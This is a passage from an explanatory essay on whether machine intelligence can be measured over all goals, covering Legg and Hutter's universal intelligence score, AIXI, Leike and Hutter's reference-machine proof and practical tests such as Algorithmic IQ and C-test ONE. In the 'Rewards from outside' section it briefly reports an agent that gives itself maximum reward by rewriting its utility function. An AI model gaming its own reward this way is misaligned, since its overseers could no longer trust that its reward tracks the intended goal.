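In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) used equilibria to study how much cycling occurs at different skill levels. They sampled strategies for a game, set aside those in the equilibrium mixture as the top layer, and repeated this with the remaining strategies until none were left. In games such as tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II, the layers tended to be small at the top and bottom and large in the middle. There are many mediocre ways to play, which can beat one another in circles, but few excellent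 ones. A learner that faces only a few opponents can therefore get stuck in the middle, while a large and varied population of opponents gives it a way to keep improving. The drop in cycles in *Digital Red Queen* is consistent with this pattern.

The picture applies to games that people enjoy playing, but not every game has that shape. Plain rock, paper, scissors has almost no room for improvement, however long two populations compete. People also choose what counts as winning. Miconi and Channon's creatures won by staying close to a cube, and a rule that rewarded lifting it would probably have favoured different bodies. A contest with varied opponents and a rating that allows for cycles can show that one system is better than another at a particular game within a particular population, but not whether the best Core War program is more advanced than the best Go program, because the two have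 no game in common.

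## Can capability be measured over every possible goal?

A Core War program and a Go program have no game in common, but in principle we could compare them by testing both on every game. Universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, works this way. It averages an agent's expected total reward over all the environments a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Each environment determines what earns reward, so averaging over all environments also averages over all goals, and nobody has to pick one. The main objections to the score concern the choice of weights.

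### Building the formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent, π, can be anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far, including a person pressing keys. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, where each reward is between 0 and 1.

The formula first needs the agent's value in a single environment. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 640 cycles the second overtakes it. Which is better depends on how much we care about early reward. Researchers usually discount later rewards at some rate, but Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure, not one for every possible rate. They therefore admit only environments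 whose total reward never exceeds 1, which makes the preference between early and late reward part of each environment. The agent's value is then its expected total reward:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Legg and Hutter weight the environments using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. The expected answer to "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

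They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. Most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. An environment's complexity, K(μ), is the length of its shortest description, and each extra bit halves its weight. A 10-bit environment thus has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million. The score adds up the weighted values over the set E of all admitted environments:

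$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

A program that plays only chess, such as IBM's Deep Blue, scores low because the rules of chess take many bits to describe and the program fails in far simpler environments. A basic learner that records which actions earned reward and usually repeats the best one would score higher. A learner that also remembers its previous actions would score higher still, because it could succeed in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. Planning ahead would also raise the score, because the learner could climb a playground slide for no reward in order to earn a large reward for sliding down.

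The formula does not use human performance, and Legg and Hutter describe the score as "in no way anthropocentric". They suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it starts by considering every computable environment and treats simpler ones as more probable. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, it learns by eliminating environments inconsistent with its observations. At each step it works out every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

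Suppose only two environments remain, one with a 2-bit description and the other with a 4-bit description. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Going right earns 0.3 in the first environment only, and going left earns 1 in the second only. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for right and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for left, so AIXI goes right. Going right also adds more to the universal intelligence score, 0.075 against 0.0625, because AIXI's probabilities come from the same weights as the score. AIXI has the maximum score by construction, and Legg and Hutter derived the score from the theory of AIXI.

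AIXI has the highest average score across all environments, but other agents can beat it in particular ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, which would start out knowing nothing about roads.

Nobody can compute either the score or AIXI's actions. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and to confirm that a program is the shortest, we would have to run every shorter one. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify them, so we can't always be sure that we have found the shortest. The score also sums over infinitely many environments, and AIXI has to calculate expectations over all of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the score "only asymptotically computable", so a practical test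 has to approximate it.

Legg and Hutter accept this because they are proposing a definition, not a test. They compare their definition with that of a random sequence as one without significant regularity. No finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random, but if we defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

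### Why the weights can't be equal

A measure over all computable environments cannot weight them equally, even though that might seem fairer than favoring simpler ones. There are infinitely many of them, so any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity.

Equal weights would not help even with a finite number of problems. Suppose a program sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to predict the third, and all eight possible sequences count equally. After 0, 0, the next bit is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, so a program is right half the time whether it predicts that the pattern will continue or break. The same is true after any other pair of bits, so no program can do better than chance. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result by showing that all methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all problems. David Wolpert and William Macready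 published the best-known version in 1997.

Learning becomes useful when some problems count for more than others. If every problem had the same weight, no learner would score better than guessing by coin flip. But if the sequence 000 has a weight of 1/4 and 001 has a weight of 1/16, a program that sees 0, 0 and predicts another 0 is right four times in five.

We also can't avoid weights by looking for an agent that does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. That method worked for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Fan because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared them on only a few dimensions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it never works if the comparison covers all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, there is a first situation in which they would choose different actions. Some computable environment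 leads to that situation, then gives full reward forever to an agent that makes the first agent's choice and nothing to one that makes the second's. Another environment does the reverse. So neither agent is at least as good as the other everywhere, even if one is AIXI and the other does nothing.

### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter's reference machine has to be universal, meaning that it can run any program that any other computer can run, but many machines meet this condition and their shortest programs differ. Suppose for simplicity that there are only three environments, with these descriptions on two machines:

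| Environment | Bits on machine 1 | Weight on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 | Weight on machine 2 | Agent A's value | Agent B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.45. On machine 2, A drops to 0.1125 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2625 and B rises to 0.0375 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6375. The ranking reverses even though the agents behave exactly as before.

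Mathematicians often treat the choice of machine as unimportant because any universal machine can imitate any other by running a program called an interpreter. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of any object by no more than the length of an interpreter. In the example, no description's length changes by more than two bits. But the weights are powers of two, so two bits can change a weight by a factor of four. An interpreter of 100 bits would be very short by ordinary standards, yet it could change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

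The choice of machine matters less for prediction than for action. Leike and Hutter explain that if a predictor uses these weights on a sequence that follows a computable rule, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. The predictor sees the correct answer after every guess, so it eventually overcomes a bad start. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never try the action that would correct a mistaken belief.

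### Leike and Hutter's proof

Leike and Hutter used this difference to show how bad a choice of reference machine can be. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as always doing nothing, there is a reference machine with a very short program for an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. An AIXI that uses this machine initially assigns a high probability to being in that environment. Nothing it observes while following the rule can lower that probability, because the environment looks the same as the normal ones until the agent breaks the rule.

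Suppose this AIXI gives the threatening environment a probability of 10/11. Breaking the rule can then earn at most 1/11 of the maximum reward on average, so AIXI will keep following the rule as long as it expects to earn more than a tenth of the maximum. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the rule correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence. AIXI follows it and earns a third of the possible reward, although it could earn half by guessing at random.

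An AIXI built on one machine can thus score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter also show that we can keep AIXI as it is and change the weights in the score instead. For example, we can give 99 per cent of the weight to an environment that gives no reward after AIXI's first action and full reward forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

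The proof shows that such machines exist, but Leike and Hutter had to construct them for the purpose. It doesn't show that two ordinary programming languages would disagree about whether a good learner beats a coin, and the score is definite once we fix the machine. The proof is more damaging to Legg and Hutter's argument that the score avoids the bias of human intelligence tests because computation doesn't belong to any culture or species. If universal machines can disagree this much, computation alone does not determine a ranking. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* had described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", which is hard to maintain after this proof.

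### Natural machines and narrower classes

One reply is that we should use only natural reference machines. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) had already listed the measure's dependence on the reference machine as a weakness, and suggested limiting how complex the machine may be. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, though it might matter a lot for agents simpler than the machine. This is plausible, but they didn't prove it, and several machines might be equally simple.

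In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines without choosing a standard in advance. In his scheme, machines imitate one another at random, and imitations that need only a short interpreter are more likely. If this process settled into a stable pattern, the machines that appeared most often could count as natural. According to Leike and Hutter, there is no such stable pattern.

We could instead require that our machine and some standard machine have short interpreters for each other, but then we have to choose the standard machine. The requirement may also be too weak. Leike and Hutter estimate that a machine whose AIXI breaks its rule only when it expects less than 1 per cent of the maximum reward can run the standard machine with an interpreter of only about 7 bits. The interpreter in the other direction can also be short if the rule is simple.

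Another reply is to restrict the environments. The dogmatic AIXI gets stuck because it believes that one wrong action would ruin everything. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which no action can do that, because the agent can always observe the current state and eventually reach any other state. If an agent like AIXI looks far enough ahead in these environments, it will eventually act optimally whatever weights it started with. But this class excludes any environment where an agent can die or do permanent damage. The weights also still affect how we rank agents that never become optimal. For example, the ranking of A and B could depend on the weights given to three environments of this kind.

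Restricting the set of environments might also keep the score relevant. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observes that Google's driving system would beat AIXI on the road and lose to it in environments unrelated to driving. If we care about driving, most of the environments in the average are irrelevant. The difficulty is deciding who chooses which ones to include. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026), who work at the e-commerce company Alibaba, call the choice of training environments a "design variable" and favour commercial supply chains.

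### The appeal to Occam's razor

Agreeing on a reference machine would still leave open why simple environments should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025), economists who study decisions under uncertainty, welcome the idea of judging agents across a wide range of environments, but they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists have found both simple things, such as elementary particles and organic molecules, and complex ones, such as galaxies and mammals. Dominitz and Manski accept that simple models can have practical advantages, such as needing less computation, but this doesn't mean that the world is simple.

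Dominitz and Manski also complain that "simplicity" is vague. Kolmogorov complexity is precise once we choose a machine, so their complaint applies to the choice of machine. Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Only a finite number of programs have any given length, so if the weights have a finite total, the share left for programs longer than a given length must shrink towards zero as that length grows. But this doesn't determine whether a 10-bit environment should count for more than a 1,000-bit one, and it doesn't require the weight to halve with every extra bit.

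Legg and Hutter could answer that they are defining intelligence, not describing the world. In one of their examples, someone lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". You get the note only if you say yes. After twelve rounds an intelligent person has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim person who says no survives, yet we wouldn't call that the more intelligent answer. On this view, intelligence means making the reasonable bet. But the bet is reasonable only if simple patterns usually continue, and Dominitz and Manski want a reason to believe that they do.

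In decision theory, as they describe it, a person first discards any option that never does better than another and does worse in at least one environment. The person then chooses among the remaining options, and there is no single best way to do this. Leike and Hutter's result means that the first step eliminates no agents if every computable environment is possible, so the whole ranking depends on the second. We could try to avoid weights by judging each agent by its worst result. In the example of the three environments, B would win on either machine, because its lowest value is 0.3 and A's is 0.2. But the set of all computable environments includes one that never gives reward, so every agent's worst result is zero and they all tie.

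### "From AGI to ASI"

Despite these problems, researchers still use the score as a theoretical guide. Legg and Hutter helped write *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report released in June and since revised. It looks at how AI might develop after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it takes to mean a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. *From AGI to ASI* places both on a continuum of Legg-Hutter scores, with AIXI at the upper end.

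Genewein and colleagues don't calculate a score for any system, and they say they don't use the measure literally. They use it to support the idea that intelligence comes in degrees and has a theoretical maximum far beyond human ability. Algorithms that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, so nothing in the theory suggests that progress must stop at the human level. But the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains, so the continuum is a poor guide to how fast real systems will improve. They also concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

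They define the points they mark on the continuum by comparison with humans. An ASI would have to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It might also have to work ten times as fast. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, people could in theory match an ASI on any task by first building one and then asking it to do the task.

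Genewein and colleagues say that readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad can restrict the score to tasks of current and future human interest. They distinguish a hard restriction, which excludes all other tasks, from a soft one, which only makes them less probable. A hard restriction would make the score anthropocentric, since human values would determine what counts. They acknowledge that it would also invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. AIXI might no longer have the highest score, because a specialist could do better on a limited set of tasks.

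A soft restriction keeps every environment in the average, and an AIXI with the new weights would still have the highest score. But the dogmatic machines also keep every environment in the average, so this alone doesn't make the weights sensible. Human interest would set the weights instead of the reference machine. In the three-environment example, if people cared mostly about environment 1, they would have a reason to use the weights from machine 1, and A would win.

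If we take either version of the option, we accept that the set of all computable tasks does not determine which system is more advanced. This is a smaller loss than it may seem, because the original score never had neutral weights. Human interest at least gives us a reason to prefer some weights to others. *On the Measure of Intelligence* goes further and treats a human frame of reference as necessary.

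### Rewards from outside

Averaging over goals also doesn't explain where goals come from. Legg and Hutter admit that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that rewards for particular agents aren't part of the universe itself. In people, this interpretation is internal, as when touching something hot causes pain. But if an agent fully controlled its own reward, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum, much as Menezes's program does when it rewrites its utility function. Legg and Hutter think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent. For convenience, they treat this system as part of the environment, so the reward always comes from outside the agent.

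The score therefore measures how good an agent is at getting whatever reward it is offered. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent which minimised reward as skilfully as AIXI maximises it would get the lowest possible score, below that of an agent that acts at random. A very capable system that ignored the reward and pursued some other goal might also score badly, so universal intelligence measures capability only for agents that pursue the rewards they are given.

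The score also doesn't distinguish good goals from bad ones. If a program describes an environment that rewards curing a disease, a few extra bits are enough to reverse the rewards, so that spreading the disease earns the most. If the reversal takes three bits, neither environment can have more than eight times the weight of the other, and which one has more depends on the reference machine. An agent that excels at both will score higher than one that can only cure the disease.

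## What happened when such tests were built and run?

Nobody can compute universal intelligence, but researchers can estimate something like it by testing agents on a sample of computer-generated tasks. These tests have ranked simple learning programs in roughly the expected order. But the first such test that people also took did not distinguish them from a very basic program.

### The anytime test

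In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test for any system, biological or artificial, at any level of intelligence and any speed. An examiner could stop it at any moment and still get a score, and a longer test would give a more accurate one. *On the hunt for universal intelligence* (2011), a press article about the project, notes that there had been no way to check whether current AI systems were more intelligent than those of 20 years earlier. Hernández-Orallo hoped such tests would make it possible to "systematically evaluate the progress of this discipline".

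Legg and Hutter's formula is a poor basis for a short exam because it gives simple environments nearly all the weight. Two agents that mastered the simple ones would get almost the same score, however much they differed on harder problems. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore gave complex environments more weight and adjusted the complexity to suit the examinee, as some computerised exams for people do. They defined four versions of the test, which differ in whether speed counts and whether the examiner can interrupt the test.

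They also restricted the environments. Each one must respond immediately, be balanced so that scores from different environments can be combined, and always let the agent's actions affect its reward. The last condition excludes the environments in Leike and Hutter's proof that stop all reward after one wrong action, as well as real tasks in which a mistake is permanent.

### People and Q-learning

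In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of this test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989. Q-learning corrects its estimates of future reward in much the same way as the Atari-playing DQN, but stores them in a table instead of a neural network.

Each exercise took place on a board of three to nine cells with randomly generated connections. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the board in the same repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see the whole board but didn't know which character was which, so a high score required identifying Good and working out where it would go next. A player who moved at random would average zero, because both characters followed the same pattern. For people, the program showed the cells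 as coloured squares and the characters as neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have revealed which one was Evil.

The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each did seven exercises of 20 to 80 moves, 350 moves in all, and Q-learning did the same. Rewards could range from −1 to 1.

| | People | Q-learning |
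|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in average reward was not statistically significant. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. So the trial, though small, is hard to reconcile with a large human advantage on these exercises.

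The measure of complexity did better. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated an environment's complexity by compressing the pattern that Good and Evil followed. One pattern of 26 symbols, for example, compressed to 19. Both people and Q-learning earned less reward when the pattern was harder to compress. Complexity accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in people's rewards and 20 per cent in Q-learning's, but it measured difficulty without being calibrated on human performance.

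Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought that the test was not general enough, and did not conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. Some of their simplifications favoured the program. They had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations on 1,000 sessions each, while the people had no comparable preparation. Good and Evil also never reacted to the player. But the researchers mainly blamed the choice of environments. If simple patterns are the most likely, there is little opportunity to build on earlier knowledge or deal with other agents, which people do well. Legg and Veness likewise suspected that algorithms are better suited than people to environments with random patterns.

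Longer exercises would probably not have helped the people. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) reports a companion trial in which Q-learning ran for 10,000 moves, which would take a person about 11 hours at four seconds a move. The trial compared it with a random agent, a "follower" that moved to Good's cell whenever Good was next to it, and an "oracle" that knew where Good would go next. In one eight-cell environment, the random agent ended near 0, the follower just under 0.5, Q-learning around 0.625 and the oracle around 0.83. Q-learning also overtook the follower on average across many environments, but took longer to do so on larger boards. The ranking is sensible, though the oracle was expected to come first because it knew Good's next move.

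The same group then looked for richer environments. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) added other learning agents, which might cooperate or compete with the one being tested. This makes the test more social, but an agent's score then depends on which other agents are present, as in the contests between evolving robots.

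### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (Algorithmic IQ), generates environments from random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Short programs come up more often, which replaces the formula's weights, so nobody has to calculate an environment's Kolmogorov complexity. This avoids a lot of computation. An earlier test, the C-test, required running more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

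In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and produces an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness discarded about one in ten programs because they took more than 1,000 computing steps in some cycle. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed. Suppose a program gives a reward of 60 for pressing left and zero for pressing right. An agent that always presses left averages 60 in the first run and −60 in the second, or zero overall. An agent that learns from its rewards will learn to press left in the first run and right in the second. It will get close to 60 in the first and close to zero in the second, or almost 30 overall.

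Any agent that ignores its rewards therefore has an expected score of zero. Leike and Hutter constructed reference machines that could give a high score to an agent that does nothing, but no reference machine can do this if every environment has the same weight as its reverse. The choice of machine can still affect how agents that learn rank against one another.

Legg and Veness tested six agents. After 100,000 cycles per environment, they finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

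1. Random, which chooses its actions at random.
2. Freq, which usually repeats the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), a more general form that includes Q(0) as a special case.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures.

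This was the order they expected. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI fell behind because it takes a long time to learn its model, while the others kept their order. More simulations per move consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Letting it learn a larger model seemed to stop helping beyond a certain size, but the measurements were too imprecise to be sure.

The order also stayed the same after several small changes to the reference machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. But these were all versions of BF, the only machine Legg and Veness tried. They were somewhat encouraged that the first one they chose had worked.

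In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský repeated the experiment with partial success. The scores of Freq and the three kinds of Q-learning agreed well with the original results, but MC-AIXI's did not. The number of available actions also seemed to matter, contrary to what Legg and Veness had reported. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, but sensitive to its settings and perhaps not complex enough. In a review, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), he nevertheless considered it the most suitable practical test for artificial systems at the time.

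*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) provides better evidence about progress. It compares Q-learning with two newer methods that train neural networks, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). PPO dates from 2017, 28 years after Q-learning. Given enough training, all three reached similar maximum scores, and the two newer methods started from lower scores than Q-learning. PPO learned faster than Vanilla Policy Gradient.

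If Algorithmic IQ were our only measure, we would see little progress from Q-learning to PPO. Neural networks are most useful when there are too many situations to list in a table, as on a video-game screen, and a machine with five symbols rarely produces such environments. The test may therefore measure performance on BF programs correctly but miss what made the newer methods an advance.

### Complexity and similarity

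In *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, Pereyda and Holder (2025) object that random programs have little to do with real problems and that a score on them doesn't show what an agent is good at. They propose keeping existing tests but weighting them less arbitrarily. For example, an ordinary average of ten similar video games and one language test mostly measures skill at video games.

They first define the complexity of a test μ as

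$$C(\mu)=\int_0^1 \mathrm{MDL}\left(\pi_{\min}^{V,\mu}\right)dV$$

where V is a level of performance from 0 to 1, π is the smallest agent that can reach that level on the test, and MDL is the length of that agent's shortest description. If a 10-bit agent can reach any level up to 0.5 and every higher level needs a 50-bit agent, the complexity is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 bits. A test is therefore complex if it takes a large agent to do well on it.

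Each test then gets a position in a space, further out if it is more complex and in a different direction if it is dissimilar to the others. The tests mark out a shape, and an agent's score is the volume that remains after its performance has scaled the shape down. In a simplified case, two completely dissimilar tests of complexity 4 and 3 form a right-angled triangle with an area of 6. An agent that gets half marks on both tests shrinks the triangle to 2 by 1.5, an area of 1.5. A specialist that gets full marks on the first test and zero on the second has the same average mark but an area of zero. A third test almost identical to the first would add very little area, so adding near-copies of a test could not raise a score much.

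The framework corrects for redundant tests, but people still supply the tests. Pereyda and Holder also base their estimate of the number of dimensions in the space on research on human abilities, which suggests 8 to 10 broad categories and perhaps more than 20. Nobody can compute the ideal complexity, so they use estimates that depend partly on which kind of agent serves as a baseline. So far they have concentrated on simple domains whose complexity and similarity they already knew, leaving large modern systems to future work. A match with those known values shows that the calculations give sensible results, but it doesn't establish that the volume measures how advanced an agent is.

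### Prediction instead of reward

In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, the philosopher and computer scientist David Gamez rejects reward as the basis of a universal measure. He gives the example of two agents that make the same good plan to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. A reward-based measure would count the stronger agent as more intelligent. He adds that people find drinking beer and watching Netflix very rewarding, though success at either is little evidence of their intelligence. In a computer, a variable called "reward" differs from one called "punishment" only in the label a person gave it.

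Gamez (2025), in *P*, measures how well an agent predicts what will happen in its normal environment. The measure, also called P, adds up the accuracy of the agent's predictions and uses Kolmogorov complexity to account for the complexity of the predictions and the perceived environment, so an agent that correctly predicts an unchanging light a thousand times should not outscore one that predicts the weather. Gamez wants to put people, animals and machines on a single ratio scale, on which one system can have twice the intelligence of another.

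He tried the measure on an agent in a virtual maze and on one that predicted time-series data. These experiments showed that the calculation was feasible but did not test whether P ranks people, animals and machines correctly. The measure also requires a "normal" environment for each agent. An animal's habitat might qualify, but someone has to choose one for a program that could run in a maze or on stock prices.

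Gamez also suggests that predictive ability and the ability to achieve goals are equivalent in AI agents. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) replies that this holds only if each system has a single goal. A network that labels images achieves its goal whenever its prediction is accurate, but an agent with several goals also has to choose between them, and accurate prediction doesn't determine which to choose. This objection doesn't affect P as a measure of prediction, but it makes P less plausible as a measure of general capability.

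### Compression and hidden patterns

A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it needs fewer bits to encode symbols it considers likely. If it gives the next symbol a probability of 1/2, it can encode that symbol in one bit, whereas a probability of 1/8 would take three bits. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) explains that the best possible predictor would compress data to its Kolmogorov complexity, which is why some researchers treat compression as equivalent to intelligence. The Hutter Prize, launched in 2006, rewards whoever compresses a file of Wikipedia text the most. Entries are scored by counting bytes, which requires no human opinion. But people wrote the text, so a program does well by finding regularities in human language and knowledge.

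The C-test, from 1998, avoided human text by asking examinees to continue letter sequences produced by short programs on a very simple machine. It measured difficulty by Kt, the length of the program in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. It excluded ambiguous items such as "a, b, b, c, c", which could continue with c if the nth letter appears n times, or with d if every letter after a appears twice, since the two rules are about equally simple. The C-test still had a serious weakness as a test of intelligence. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a relatively simple program could do well on IQ tests, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues infer that such programs could also do well on C-tests.

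*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes a recent successor, SuperARC, by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues. It uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences of increasing complexity, and treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination to be removed. When asked for the pattern behind a sequence, large language models mostly answered with the equivalent of "print the sequence", which reproduces it without compressing it. Hernández-Orallo finds this unsurprising in such a narrow setting, and criticises the test for allowing items with rival continuations. He is the author of a competing test, but that criticism is sound, because a model shouldn't lose marks for finding a different, equally simple rule.

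His own new test, C-test ONE, takes nearly the opposite approach to culture. It uses a language model as the reference machine, and the "program" behind a sequence can be an ordinary phrase. For "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", the phrase might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The phrase's length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to it given the sequence. If that probability is one in 2²⁰, the phrase counts as 20 bits long. If the model then needs 1,024 tokens to work out the continuation, the running time adds 10 bits, for a total of 30. The true Kt is the lowest total for any phrase that works, so each total that researchers find is an upper limit on it.

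An examiner can start with the rule and work forwards to the sequence, which is much easier than recovering the rule from the sequence. Models with about 14 billion parameters could therefore verify items that much stronger models couldn't solve. Hernández-Orallo gave a first set of items to twelve language models, and their success fell as estimated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The verified items beyond the reach of the strongest model, which he labels GPT5Sol, spanned about 190 bits, which leaves plenty of room on the scale for future models. The results also suggest that current models can recover the patterns behind the easier items, though the items differ too much from SuperARC's to show how the same models would do on SuperARC.

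C-test ONE doesn't use human baselines, but it still depends on human culture. A list of English monarchs is an easy item because the reference model learned it from human texts. An alien brilliant at finding patterns would fail it if it had never heard of England. Hernández-Orallo openly accepts this dependence as a way to settle the choice of reference machine, which earlier tests had left arbitrary.

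### Validation by human judgement

Psychologists can check a human intelligence test against other evidence of intelligence. Gamez gives the example of someone who gets top grades, earns a first-class degree at MIT and publishes groundbreaking physics. If that person gets a low score, we conclude that the test is faulty. We have no comparable evidence for octopuses or most machines, so it is hard to show that a test given to them measures more than the ability to pass it.

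Researchers have mostly judged these tests by whether the results matched their own expectations. Legg and Veness took the fact that agents finished in the expected order as evidence in favour of Algorithmic IQ. When people did not beat Q-learning on the test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, the researchers counted this against their test. Hernández-Orallo reports a correlation of 0.76 between ability on C-test ONE and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many existing benchmarks. With only twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. If the correlation were perfect, the new test would add no information about which model is better beyond what the human-written benchmarks already provide, although it could still measure models too capable for those benchmarks.

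Some expected rankings don't depend on human judgement about intelligence. Q(λ) includes Q(0) as a special case, so with the best settings it can't do worse, apart from sampling error. But this would hold for any choice of environments, including absurd ones, so finding this ranking tells us little about whether Legg and Veness chose good environments. The order of Q-learning and MC-AIXI does depend on the environments, and Vadinský's results differed from Legg and Veness's on that order.

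It is reasonable to expect a new test to agree somewhat with human judgement at first. Early thermometers had to match people's sense of hot and cold roughly, or nobody would have thought they measured temperature. People later trusted thermometers over their own senses because different thermometers gave matching readings, and those readings helped explain other things, such as when water boils. A universal test could earn trust if versions using very different reference machines ranked agents alike, or if its scores predicted how well agents would do on unrelated problems. The 2011 trial, a first attempt with seven exercises, could not give us such a reason to trust its result over our belief that people are more intelligent than Q-learning.

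## Can the speed of adapting to new problems be the measure?

Q-learning had far more preparation than the people it matched in the 2011 trial, but the final scores don't reflect this. Some researchers would therefore rank systems by how quickly they learn to solve problems new to them. These measures apply to a single system within its lifetime, whereas Lo and Zhao's recovery rates describe how fast a population adapts.

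### Wang's definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that the system has limited processing power, must respond in real time and may face any kind of task. A doctor who meets an unknown disease in an emergency ward works under such conditions, with too little information about the disease and too little time to consider every treatment. A program that looks up each answer in a complete table doesn't fit the definition, however many questions it can answer, because it already has all the knowledge it needs.

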